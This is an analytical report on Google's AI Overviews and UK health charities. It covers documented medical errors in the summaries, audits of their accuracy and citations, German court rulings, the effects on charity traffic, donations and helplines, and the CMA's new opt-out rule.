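Someone who gets a correct answer from an AI Overview without opening a charity's website may have lost very little. Search researchers call this "good abandonment", which *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) defines as a search that meets a person's need without a click. Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation called it a positive outcome. But if the answer is wrong, the charity has lost a visitor and that person may be worse off than before they searched.

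Accuracy also matters for people who would never have visited a charity's website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of searches that trigger an Overview ended without a click even when the researchers had hidden the Overview. Those people would have seen only the rest of the results page. An Overview can inform or mislead them without either effect showing up in a charity's traffic figures.

### Errors that charities found

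Eleven organisations contributed examples of bad answers to the 2025 document that Patient Information Forum compiled with Marie Curie and Macmillan.

The most alarming example came from Pancreatic Cancer UK. An AI Overview listed high-fat foods among those people with pancreatic cancer should avoid. Many of these patients need those foods to keep their weight up, and some have to gain weight before they can have treatment. The advice is easy to believe because it resembles what doctors tell many other people.

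The British Liver Trust searched for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Overview gave figures that were right only for adult men. Three of its sources were American and one was Indian, and both countries use different standards from the UK. The charity warned that the figures could differ from British normal ranges by up to a factor of 10.

Even the correct British range could have misled people. Some patients with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader whose result was within the range could skip an important follow-up appointment. And 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver.

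In the MS Society's example, the Overview treated secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage that follows primary progressive MS, perhaps because "secondary" usually comes after "primary". They are separate diagnoses with different treatments and outcomes, and secondary progressive MS develops from a third type, relapsing-remitting MS. The charity feared that people who believed the summary would pursue the wrong treatment or give up on treatment.

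Other charities complained about foreign sources more than false statements. When Melanoma Focus searched for uveal melanoma, the AI answer linked to an outdated 2016 journal article, Wikipedia and an American organisation, but not to the charity's own UK guidelines. The Migraine Trust found Overviews that listed drugs unavailable in the UK, or gave American brand names for drugs that British pharmacies may sell under another name. A British patient who relied on those answers might ask their GP for something the GP can't prescribe.

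### How the MS Society corrected an answer

The MS Society published a web page that answered the question directly, and the Overview then gave the right answer. Overviews draw on current web pages, so a clear new page can change an answer by itself. Patient Information Forum says the charity "retrained the result", but Google probably did not retrain anything.

The page may not have been the cause, though. Patient Information Forum also complains that it is "virtually impossible" to get the same answer twice, even with identical wording, so the error might have disappeared anyway. To check this, the charity would have needed to run the search many times before and after publishing the page.

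The bigger problem is that the MS Society found the mistake by chance. Patients word their questions in thousands of ways, and a charity can't check the answer to every version, let alone write a page for each. Patient Information Forum calls this approach unsustainable for charities already short of resources. Publishing the right information doesn't guarantee credit for it either. Bupa found an Overview that cited a dental practice's word-for-word copy of a Bupa article instead of the original.

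### What hand-picked examples can show

People who know the disease well checked the answers in these examples, which is an advantage over most of the larger studies. The examples show that Google has given patients some seriously wrong information, but they can't show how often, because the charities were looking for mistakes and had no reason to send in the summaries that were fine.

Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* reports that, in a survey of charities, almost half of members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in Overviews. This doesn't show whether errors are rare or common, because we don't know how many answers the members had read. If 1% of answers were wrong and each member had read 60 of them, about 45% would have seen at least one error. If 11% were wrong and each had read only five,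 about 44% would have.

### The Guardian's investigation

The errors reached a much wider audience in January 2026, when the Guardian published an investigation into Overviews on health. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* describe the pancreatic cancer advice, which Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". The Guardian also reported the problem with liver blood tests and, according to Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*, errors about women's cancer tests that could lead people to ignore real symptoms.

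Patient Information Forum says it worked with the Guardian on the series, and the pancreatic and liver examples match those in the forum's own 2025 document. The Guardian's investigation is therefore not independent evidence that such errors are common, but it does suggest that they persisted. The charities had presented that document to Google in July 2025, so if the Guardian ran new searches, two of the most dangerous answers were still appearing months later.

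Google's reply included the line that became the Tom's Guide headline, "We work to make broad improvements". Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* reported that Google also took down some of the summaries, and gave the liver search as an example. Removing a summary protects people who type that search, because they see the ordinary list of links instead, but it doesn't help people who ask about the same blood test in words that still trigger an Overview.

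Google seems to do some of this screening automatically. Hu and colleagues examined the code of results pages and found 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden summaries had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden summaries also contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. The pancreatic advice may have passed the screening because it was relevant, fluent and uncontroversial, and only someone who knew the disease would notice that it was wrong.

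### Do the answers match their sources?

To find out how common errors are, researchers need a large sample of searches not selected for bad answers. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 single factual claims and compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited.

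The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the point. For the other 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. Human reviewers rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, agreed with 98, and found the other two too lenient.

An unsupported claim can still be true. One such claim was that a company called AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella music festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim may well be true. The researchers also did not read social media posts, which some Overviews cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

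A claim supported by its source can still be wrong. If an Overview accurately copies a liver test range from an American hospital's website, the claim counts as supported but misleads a British patient. The same goes for an accurate summary of out-of-date guidelines. Several of the charities' complaints would not have counted as errors in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study.

Health had the highest share of supported claims of the 19 topics, at 94.8%. At the average of 13 claims per Overview, that is roughly two unsupported claims for every three health Overviews. But the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and people search for trending health topics for different reasons than they search for myeloma. An Overview appeared for just 27% of these health searches, far below the 70% or so that Torchbox found for NHS conditions.

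A larger medical study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), had a much worse result. It put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

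The studies' results differ partly because they checked the answers differently. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages attached to it. Agnoli and colleagues also used longer and harder questions. Their checking program was stricter than the human reviewers, and although they tried to correct for this, the corrected figure still has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%.

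Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's citations supported it and how well it scored on medical accuracy and completeness. Overviews without any citations did about as well as those with them. The model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or it may write an answer and look for matching sources afterwards. They could not tell which. Either way, readers can't treat links as a sign that the answer is right.

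This is hard to reconcile with the MS Society's success, since a new page should not have helped if the model largely ignores what it retrieves. Perhaps retrieved pages matter most for narrow questions that few other websites answer clearly. The study measured an average across thousands of questions and would not have detected a benefit limited to narrow ones.

### Are the answers medically right?

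Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built for chatbots. Doctors had written a marking scheme for every question, with points for what a good answer should include and penalties for specific mistakes. A language model, GPT-4.1, then marked the Overviews.

| Measure | Overviews marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
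| Made a harmful or inaccurate claim that doctors had warned against | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Advised suitably urgent care in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |
| Share of accuracy points earned | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Share of completeness points earned | 2,922 | 21.6% |

The results in the top two rows differ because the general check was easier to pass. It covered anything incorrect in an answer, while each warning named a particular mistake. In one question, the mistake was to recommend testing a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. Of the Overviews that passed the general check, 28% contained a claim the doctors had warned against. If a capable model misses such errors until it is told what to look for, a worried patient probably will too.

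The 22.2% covers only questions where doctors could foresee a specific mistake, and those are probably the riskier ones, so it is not the error rate for all health searches. If none of the other Overviews contained anything harmful, the share for the whole set would be about 13%. The marking is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another, which is respectable, but many verdicts are still disputable.

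Overviews lost roughly 41 of every 100 available points for missing content (89% of the total loss) and five for stated errors, so it would be just as misleading to call them only 54% accurate. The marking scheme also favoured long chatbot replies over summaries averaging 283 words. Omissions still matter for the charities' argument, because the facts that don't fit in a summary, such as the caveats to the liver test range, are the reason to read a full page.

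The main reason for caution is that the questions averaged 44 words, and few people type that much into Google. The conclusions held when the researchers kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, but even those are much longer than a search like "myeloma symptoms". On the simplest questions, Overviews earned 77% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 36% on the most complex. Some of that gap is because simple questions were marked against more general criteria, which were easier to meet. But Overviews may be best at answering the searches where charities have probably lost the most readers, such as those about what leukaemia is.

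Hu and colleagues tested more ordinary questions in April 2025, running 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Most were real questions that people had typed into a search engine. On 322 results pages, Google displayed both an Overview and a featured snippet, a passage copied from a single website. The two conflicted on 32% of those pages. Usually they gave different numbers, or different conditions for when something was safe, and only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright. A conflict doesn't show which answer was wrong, and Google has changed the model several times since.

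Only 11% of those Overviews suggested seeing a health professional, but there is no agreed standard for which questions need that advice, and a parent who asks how to burp a baby doesn't need a doctor. In the emergencies that Agnoli and colleagues tested, where such advice matters most, about 95% of Overviews recommended suitably urgent care, but those for 21 emergencies did not.

None of these studies checked the accuracy of the web pages that people would have read instead. An error rate of 13% would be a strong reason to hide Overviews if those pages were nearly always right, but a much weaker one if they were wrong just as often. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, an older study that did not cover Overviews, gives some idea of how accurate ordinary Google results are. Four doctors graded answers about gynaecological cancers, and gave one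 of the top two accuracy scores to 67% of Google's answers and 87% of those from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. People were getting poor answers from Google without Overviews too, though a reader who reached a specialist charity's page would probably have done better.

A chatbot can explain a disease well and still fail to recognise it in a patient. Patient Information Forum reports that when staff at The Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, posed as patients with key symptoms, ChatGPT missed signs of cancer and gave inappropriate medical advice.

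### Does Google choose good sources?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the websites cited in Overviews were more credible on average than the others on the first page of results. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the others 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on ratings by experts and members of the public. But half of the first-page links led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which lowered the first-page average. The advantage disappears near the top of the results, where most people click. The first link scored 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the sites in the Overview.

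Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five search results on four of six measures of quality for the health questions they tested. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and public bodies such as the NHS. Fewer than half of the top five results were cited in the Overview, so a charity can rank well for a search and still be missing from the summary above its link.

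All three audits used American searches, so they can't test the complaint that British patients get American information. A fairly easy test would be to run the same few thousand health questions from a British address and count how many of the cited pages are British.

### What the charities asked for

Patient Information Forum and its partners wanted UK health summaries suspended until Google had fixed the accuracy and safety problems. They also asked Google to put verified UK sources first, send people with critical questions to NHS-approved content, warn readers that summaries may be wrong, and tell them how to find a health professional.

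Putting UK sources first would help most with the liver tests and the migraine drugs, where the information was wrong for the UK. It might not have prevented the multiple sclerosis error, which seems to have come from the model's reasoning rather than a poor source. If an answer's accuracy has little to do with its citations, as Agnoli and colleagues found, better sources alone will leave many mistakes. Suspending the AI answers would remove all the errors, but people who would not have clicked on a link would also lose the correct answers.

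The charities proposed that Google identify reliable publishers using the PIF TICK, a quality mark run by Patient Information Forum and held by about 150 organisations. YouTube, which Google owns, already uses the mark as a basis for choosing health videos to promote, so the proposal is practical, though Patient Information Forum would gain influence if Google adopted it.

In 2026 Patient Information Forum formed a coalition with Marie Curie, Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation, and gathered support for an open letter asking ministers to lead a UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information. The letter cited the fall in charities' traffic, argued that the public might be missing professional support, and pointed out that Google had called for an independent regulator in the United States. But Google's proposal concerned frontier AI, the most advanced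 models, so it is not an endorsement of rules for health summaries.

### The German rulings

Patient Information Forum also argued that a German court had held Google liable for false statements in its Overviews. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave that judgment on 28 May in a case that did not concern health. Two related publishing companies complained that a search for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began "Yes" and accused them of dishonest practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding that word.

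German law usually holds a search engine responsible for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges decided that this protection did not apply because the Overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had organised the material in its own words and linked the publishers to other companies, which none of the cited pages did. The judges added that people need search engines, but not Overviews, to use the internet.

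Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the Overview read as a complete answer and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every summary. They banned Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

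The judgment is narrower than some of the headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The judges did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains. They did not need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not compared the Overview with its sources.

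Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich decision as part of a pattern in which courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the question in an appeal from Hamm. None of these decisions binds a British court.

For a charity, the closest parallel to the Munich case comes from The Lullaby Trust, which gives advice on safe sleep for babies. According to an Overview, the charity had worked with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The charity says it never did, and that Purflo's products conflict with its advice. The publishers' lawsuit was also about false statements concerning named organisations, unlike the wrong advice about what to eat with pancreatic cancer.

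In September 2025, the Frankfurt court considered a complaint from a group of doctors about an Overview's account of penis enlargement surgery, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reported. The doctors lost, but the judges accepted that "an objectively incorrect statement" in an Overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, especially on a medical subject, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. The doctors sued under competition law and the publishers sued to protect their reputation, so neither case establishes what Google would owe a patient who followed bad advice.

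## What a lost visit costs a charity

Even when an Overview is completely accurate, a charity can lose a donation, a helpline call or a forum member if the reader doesn't visit its website. Few organisations have reported such losses so far, but most of these losses would be hard to see in the figures they keep.

### Donations this year

Russ Peach told McPhee that donations to The Brain Tumour Charity held fairly steady despite the 27% fall in traffic, because campaigns rather than information pages bring them in. According to American figures in TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising*, 1.6% of visitors to non-profit websites donated, and donations averaged $1.33 per visitor. That average includes people who had just clicked a donation link in an email, so multiplying it by the number of lost visits would give a misleading estimate of lost donations.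 Suppose 60 of every 100 visitors come for information and bring in 10 cents each, while the other 40 bring in about $3.18 each. If the charity loses 27 of the information visitors, its traffic falls by 27% but its online income by only 2%.

Commercial health publishers lose money much faster than charities, because they sell advertising on the pages people no longer open. Ziff Davis wrote off $54.8 million against its health media business as advertising revenue fell, according to PPC Land's *Blood Cancer UK loses 53% of leukaemia page views to Google AI* (2026).

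In Patient Information Forum's 2025 survey, 1 in 10 respondents, or about six health organisations, said falling traffic was affecting their income. The published results don't include the size of the losses or how the organisations traced them to traffic. The survey closed in October, before the Christmas appeals. That could matter a good deal, since the American non-profits in M+R's study received 37% of their online revenue in December.

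Search brings in more money than Peach's account might suggest. Uchida reported that it supplied nearly 30% of annual online revenue at the American non-profits Blue State studied. If that income had fallen by 35%, as their search traffic did, they would have lost about a tenth of their online revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because many donors search for a charity by name. Chris Maddocks of Blue State said such searches don't produce Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found that some navigational searches do, but without a measurable loss of clicks.

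Online revenue at M+R's non-profits rose 15% in 2025 while their search traffic fell. M+R attributes the rise to that year's surge of public support, and the largest increases, of 37%, were at public broadcasters and at hunger and poverty organisations. Income might have risen even more if search traffic had held up, so the rise is weak evidence that the lost visits did no harm.

### Future donors

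Charities could be losing future donors who would first have come to an information page, even though donations are steady in 2026. Maddocks told Uchida that Overviews cause "a reduction in donor pipeline" as well as an immediate loss of revenue. The effect could take years to appear, especially in money left in wills.

None of the studies of charity traffic has measured this effect. Researchers would have to follow people from their first visit to an information page to their first gift, then estimate how many would have found the charity anyway. Blue State's 30% doesn't separate donors who looked up a disease from those who typed in a charity's name. It may also miss some of search's value. If a woman finds a charity through Google in March, signs up for its newsletter and gives after an email in December, a charity that credits each gift to the last link clicked will count her as an email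 donor.

M+R's data gives some idea of what each lost donor is worth. New donors supplied 31% of online revenue in 2025, but only 24% of new donors gave again the following year, compared with 66% of people with a longer record of giving. If a charity's donors follow those rates and give the same amount each year they donate, a new donor gives for an average of 1 + 0.24 ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 1.7 years.

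The missing number is the share of readers who ever become donors. The averages of 1.6% and $1.33 imply about $83 per donor. Suppose a charity loses 100,000 readers, and one in 1,000 of them would have become a donor who gave $83 a year. The charity would eventually lose about $14,000. If the rate were one in 100, it would lose about $140,000. A charity that doesn't know which rate is closer to its own can't tell whether the lost traffic seriously threatens its income.

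Visitors from AI tools have not made up for the loss. At the non-profits Blue State studied, they stayed over 70% longer than other visitors but donated at only about an eighth of the average rate, according to Uchida. Their average gift was $250, compared with $210 for other donors, so each visit brought in roughly 15% as much as a typical one. Only 2% of the traffic came from AI tools. Maddocks expects more of these visitors to donate once people can do so inside the tools.

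Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation told McPhee that people who still come to its website "often seem to arrive with a clearer purpose", such as finding support or donating. Kellogg Insight's *As AI eats web traffic, don't panic, evolve* describes a similar pattern at businesses. Visitors can seem keener on average just because the less interested ones have stopped coming. If 16 of 1,000 visitors donate and 270 of the others stop coming, the donation rate rises from 1.6% to 2.2% with no extra donors.

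### Which charities donors find

AI search could also change where people give. In *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, Dunckelman and Pfeifer imagine a woman who reads about children dying from preventable causes and wants to help. A few years ago, a search would have given her a long list of links, and she might have spent an hour comparing charities. They argue that AI is narrowing the ways donors find organisations to support.

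Most donors probably never spent as much as an hour researching a charity. In Blue State's survey of 1,728 donors, 4.5% used AI to find or research causes, and word of mouth and social media were more common ways to discover a charity than search engines, according to Uchida. The 4.5% may leave out people who read an AI Overview after an ordinary Google search.

A 2024 experiment suggests that a search tool can influence which charities receive gifts. Researchers asked 291 American donors to choose a charity for a $50 donation, and randomly assigned them to use either a search platform run by Giving Compass or ordinary internet tools. Giving Compass' *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive* reports that the two groups gave at almost the same rates and in almost the same amounts, but to different charities. The platform prompted donors to consider local organisations, so the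 experiment doesn't show which charities Google's answers would favour. It does suggest that one charity could lose donations to another with little change in total giving.

Even famous charities can perform poorly in AI search. Charity Times' *Charities benefitting from AI’s online search revolution revealed* reports that the consultancy Platypus Digital rated 15 well-known UK charities on their performance in AI search. Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation, the RSPCA and Mind each scored nine out of ten. BBC Children in Need scored four and The Salvation Army three, partly because their websites contain little general information.

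These scores are a poor guide to lost donations because they largely reflect how often AI systems use a charity's information, not how often they recommend it to potential donors. Children in Need may lose very little because it has a famous television appeal. A small charity that donors discover only by searching for a cause is at greater risk, but Platypus rated only famous charities.

### Helplines and the turn to chatbots

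More than 6 in 10 respondents to Patient Information Forum's survey had not noticed a fall in demand for their services, although some reported less demand for helplines and user forums. More than 6 in 10 of all respondents had lost website sessions. Those two groups must overlap, so at least a fifth of respondents had lost traffic without noticing a drop in demand. Patient Information Forum says that around 10% of organisations at the March 2025 roundtable, or about seven, reported fewer calls to their helplines.

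A busy helpline can lose callers without anyone noticing. Suppose 1,000 people ring each month and the staff can answer 700. If AI answers cut the number of callers to 800, the staff still answer 700, but some people who would have rung never learn that the helpline exists.

When calls fall, a charity can't tell from the number alone whether anyone is worse off. Some of the missing callers may have had a simple factual question and no longer needed to ring, but others may have been frightened by a diagnosis and needed to talk to a nurse. If AI answers are mainly replacing calls about simple questions, the remaining calls should be longer and more difficult on average, which a charity could check in its records.

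In Mind's survey, among people who had used a chatbot instead of formal mental health support, 31% said they preferred AI, 18% said they couldn't get formal support and 11% said the available support didn't meet their needs. The survey asked about services such as GPs, talking therapies and counselling, so it doesn't measure whether Mind's own services lost users. 84% of respondents said it was important to have access to a human alongside AI tools.

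Mind's survey found that about one in five people had used chatbots this way in the previous year, while Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* gives a much higher figure. The second poll may have counted anyone who had ever used one this way, not only in the previous year. Its age breakdown is more useful to a charity. Usage was 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and 15% among those aged 55 and over, so a youth charity has more reason than one for older people to expect its callers to try a chatbot first.

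Chatbots can also create work for charities. Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but between January and July of that year they made up nearly 10% of all the concerns reported to it. Some of that rise may come from staff learning to recognise and record such cases. Mind has set up a 12-month commission on AI to examine, among other questions, how AI affects the way people seek help and reach support.

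### Why Blood Cancer UK's forum grew

While Blood Cancer UK's disease pages lost readers, page views on its online forum rose by 86% and the forum's "average rate of engagement" rose by 143%, according to McPhee. Kate Keightley saw a "growing appetite for lived experience" that an AI summary can't satisfy.

That may be true, but the percentages don't show whether the forum attracted anyone new, since existing members could raise page views by reading more threads. Keightley also gave no counts. If the forum had started with 1,000 views a month and the leukaemia page with 10,000, the forum would have gained 860 and the page would have lost 5,300. "Engagement" could mean several things. In Google Analytics, the engagement rate is the share of visits that last more than ten seconds or include some further activity. If that was the measure, it must have started below about 41%, because the reported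 increase would otherwise have taken it past 100%.

The best outside evidence for Keightley's view is the rise in Reddit comments after Overviews arrived. Google lets Reddit's sexually explicit forums appear in ordinary search results but bars them from Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) uses this rule to compare 70,683 general forums with 34,329 adult ones before and after August 2024, when Overviews expanded to the UK and five other countries. Relative to the adult forums, daily comments in the general forums rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

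The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in forums about opinions and personal experience as in forums about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can replace a page of facts but works more like an advertisement for a discussion. This is consistent with what happened to a charity whose leukaemia page lost readers while its patient forum gained them.

The dates fit much less well. Most of Reddit's gain disappeared after AI Mode became available worldwide in August 2025. In the experience-based forums, the gain fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than five. Blood Cancer UK's forum grew over the twelve months to August 2026, and almost all of that period came after AI Mode's worldwide launch. If the forum had followed Reddit's pattern, Overviews would have given it a smaller boost in that year than in the year before.

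The Reddit result itself also calls for caution. Zhang and colleagues looked for false effects around three earlier events, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google, and found no similar rise. But those checks don't cover Google's August 2024 core update. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. Overviews are unlikely to cite a charity's forum as often.

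Google has given forums more space in its ordinary results since it introduced a "Discussions and Forums" feature in 2022, according to Mackereth and Foong. This could have raised traffic to Blood Cancer UK's forum even if readers' interest in personal stories had not changed. However, KampaignLab's *Reddit, YouTube, and Forums in the SERP* (2026) reports that forums lost visibility in Google during 2026. KampaignLab is a marketing blog, so this is weak evidence, but if it is right, Google's promotion of forums is less likely to explain the later part of the growth.

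Blood Cancer UK may also have promoted or improved the forum. The charity could narrow down the causes by checking Search Console, which reports clicks from Google's forum results separately. For now, the forum's growth shows that a charity can lose readers on one part of its site and gain activity on another. But some of Patient Information Forum's members reported declines, which suggests that other charities can't count on similar growth.

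### Is a good answer enough?

Batchelor sees an answer as a success even without a visit, as long as the information is trusted, based on evidence and useful to the reader. When an Overview meets those conditions, he considers the result "very much part of our mission".

The Patient Information Forum and its partners reply that readers miss context and support they did not know to look for. They worry most about people who are panicking, struggle to read or have little experience online, because these people need more context and may find it harder to get from a summary to its source.

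One of Mind's examples shows how an adult who was hearing voices could get a decent answer and still find nobody to call. Overviews for "hearing voices" and "psychosis" were broadly correct, but they directed people to poor resources such as WebMD, or to Voice Collective, a service only for young people. The link for Voice Collective went to Childline.

How much this matters depends on how many readers would have used the extra help. Suppose one in 200 readers of a charity's symptoms page goes on to ring its helpline. If 10,000 people read an accurate Overview instead, the charity loses 50 callers. Batchelor would be right about nearly all of these readers, but Patient Information Forum would be right about the 50 who would have called. The proportion who call will be lower for a charity that mainly publishes information than for one with specialist nurses on the phone.

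Charities can estimate part of this proportion by counting how often visitors from search tap the helpline number on an information page. Google could also reduce the loss without bringing back the visits. Patient Information Forum asked Google to show clearly visible "support options at every stage". An Overview with the right helpline number might reach some of those 50 people, as well as others who would never have opened the charity's page.

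## What charities can do: be cited, opt out or offer something else

A charity can try to get its pages cited more often in Google's AI answers, withdraw its pages from those answers, or put its effort into things that an AI answer can't replace. It can't make Google put its helpline number in an AI Overview.

### Getting cited more often

Save the Children has tried to become more visible in AI answers. Ruby Harrison-Stock told Press Gazette that the charity's appearances in AI Overviews had risen by 303%. Its clicks fell despite the extra appearances.

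In Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, an appearance means only that someone was shown a link, not that they visited the site. Save the Children's figure may not count readers at all. Google began reporting these impressions only in June 2026, so the charity's comparison with the previous summer probably came from a commercial tracking tool. Such tools typically run a fixed list of searches and count the Overviews that link to the site, so a search that ten people make each month can count as much as one that 10,000 people make.

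Suppose a charity's links used to appear in Overviews 5,000 times a month and now appear 20,000 times. If one appearance in 100 leads to a click, the charity gains 150 visits a month. If monthly clicks on its ordinary links fell by 400 over the same year, it still has 250 fewer visits a month than before. If the 150 extra visitors donated at the American average rate of 1.6%, they would make two or three donations, though the actual number would probably be lower.

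Some of the rise may not be due to Save the Children's efforts. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that the company has increased the number of links in its AI responses, which gives every site more chances to appear. One Further found that the share of relevant citations going to its 100 museums and theatres rose from 6% to 16% in a year, and it is unlikely that they all became good at AI search at the same time.

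Mind also lost traffic, even though AI answers often ranked it above the NHS, according to Platypus Digital ratings reported by Charity Times.

#### What the research supports

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web content so that AI answers mention or cite it more often. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of GEO, nearly all from November 2023 to July 2026. The studies differ a good deal in their terms, measures and standards of evidence, so their results are hard to combine.

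People still quote the gains in visibility reported in the field's founding paper, published in November 2023. Martinez accepts those gains within the experiment but points out that they depend on the model already having the page. Google has to find a page before the model can cite it, and the experiment left out that step.

Suppose Google retrieves a charity's myeloma page for 10 of every 100 searches about the disease, and the model cites it in four of those 10. A rewrite that raises the four to six would count as a 50% improvement in an experiment that always gives the model the page. On Google, the charity would be cited in 6% of searches instead of 4%. But if the rewrite also made the page rank lower, so that Google retrieved it for only six searches in 100, the model would cite it in 3.6% of searches, which is less than before the rewrite.

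Martinez also finds that the founding paper's results do not establish a lasting effect on traffic. A lasting effect is doubtful because Google changed the models behind its AI answers several times in 2026, and a style of writing that suits one model may not suit the next. Competitors can also copy any trick that works, and an Overview has room for a limited number of sources.

Google recommends unique, "non-commodity" content, clear organisation, a good page experience, and high-quality images and video. Being unique is difficult for a health charity, because some of its content has to match what other sites say. Every accurate page about MGUS, for example, has to give much the same definition, and a more original one would probably be worse.

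#### Advice that wins citations and loses visits

Platypus Digital's explanations for its scores are sensible but untested. The charities that did best concentrate on one issue, give practical specialist advice and lay out their pages so that AI systems can easily extract information. For example, AI systems relied heavily on Cancer Research UK's tables of cancer incidence and survival rates. Matt Collins, the consultancy's managing director, blamed poor results on research kept in PDFs, website code that hides content, and charities that try to be "an expert in 47 different topics" when they specialise in three.

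A comparison of 15 famous charities can't separate the effect of these habits from the effect of the charities' subjects. Platypus noted that few people search for the topics on The Salvation Army's website, which scored three out of ten, and better formatting would not change that. Still, moving a report from a PDF to a web page takes little work and helps anyone reading on a phone, so it is worth doing even if it has little effect on AI answers.

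Other parts of the advice are riskier. Platypus suggested that BBC Children in Need write guides to fundraising ideas, because many people search for them. But guides and how-to articles lost more than 20% of their Google visits at the UK publishers in the AOP's study. A page of 20 ideas for a school fundraiser is easy to summarise, and a teacher who has read the summary has little reason to open the page. Children in Need could raise its score from four to eight this way and gain hardly any visitors.

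Seeking citations makes most sense for a charity that, like the Mental Health Foundation, counts an accurate answer as a success in itself. It should check whether the answers are right as well as how often they cite it. It could ask Google the same 50 questions every month and record whether each answer is correct, links to the charity and gives a helpline number. This would also show whether a correction like the MS Society's had lasted.

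### What the UK rule requires

Until this year, website owners couldn't stay out of Overviews without weakening how their pages appeared in ordinary search. The nosnippet tag kept a page's text out of Overviews but also removed the description beneath its ordinary link, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains. Under the CMA's Publisher Conduct Requirement, Google must offer a separate choice about Overviews.

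The CMA could impose the rule because it had given Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. A 2024 law lets the regulator set requirements for how companies with that status behave. Google accounts for more than 90% of UK searches, according to PPC Land (2026).

Charities have the same rights as newspapers under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which counts "any party that makes content available on the web" as a publisher. Foreign charities qualify too, but Google's duties on controls, data and attribution cover only the AI answers it shows to people in the UK.

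Google must let publishers stop it from using their content to train its AI models or to ground the models' answers. Both controls must cover AI features in search and products outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. Google may not rank a site lower in its ordinary results for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that a site that opts out should also keep features such as the snippet under its link.

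| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the rule, and Google starts testing an opt-out with some UK sites |
| 17 June 2026 | Google starts acting on site owners' choices |
| 31 August 2026 | Google's opt-out reaches all websites worldwide |
| 3 December 2026 | Most duties take effect, including opt-outs for sections of a site, click data, clear attribution and the ban on retaliation |
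| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| 3 March 2027 | Google must offer opt-outs for individual pages |
| 3 July 2027 | Google's second compliance report is due |
| 10 October 2030 | The rule expires, unless the CMA changes or ends it sooner |

Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes the Google notice that gives the worldwide date, and PPC Land gives the reporting dates. The main duties have only just taken effect, so the CMA has not yet received the report in which Google must explain how far it has complied.

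#### Clicks and credit

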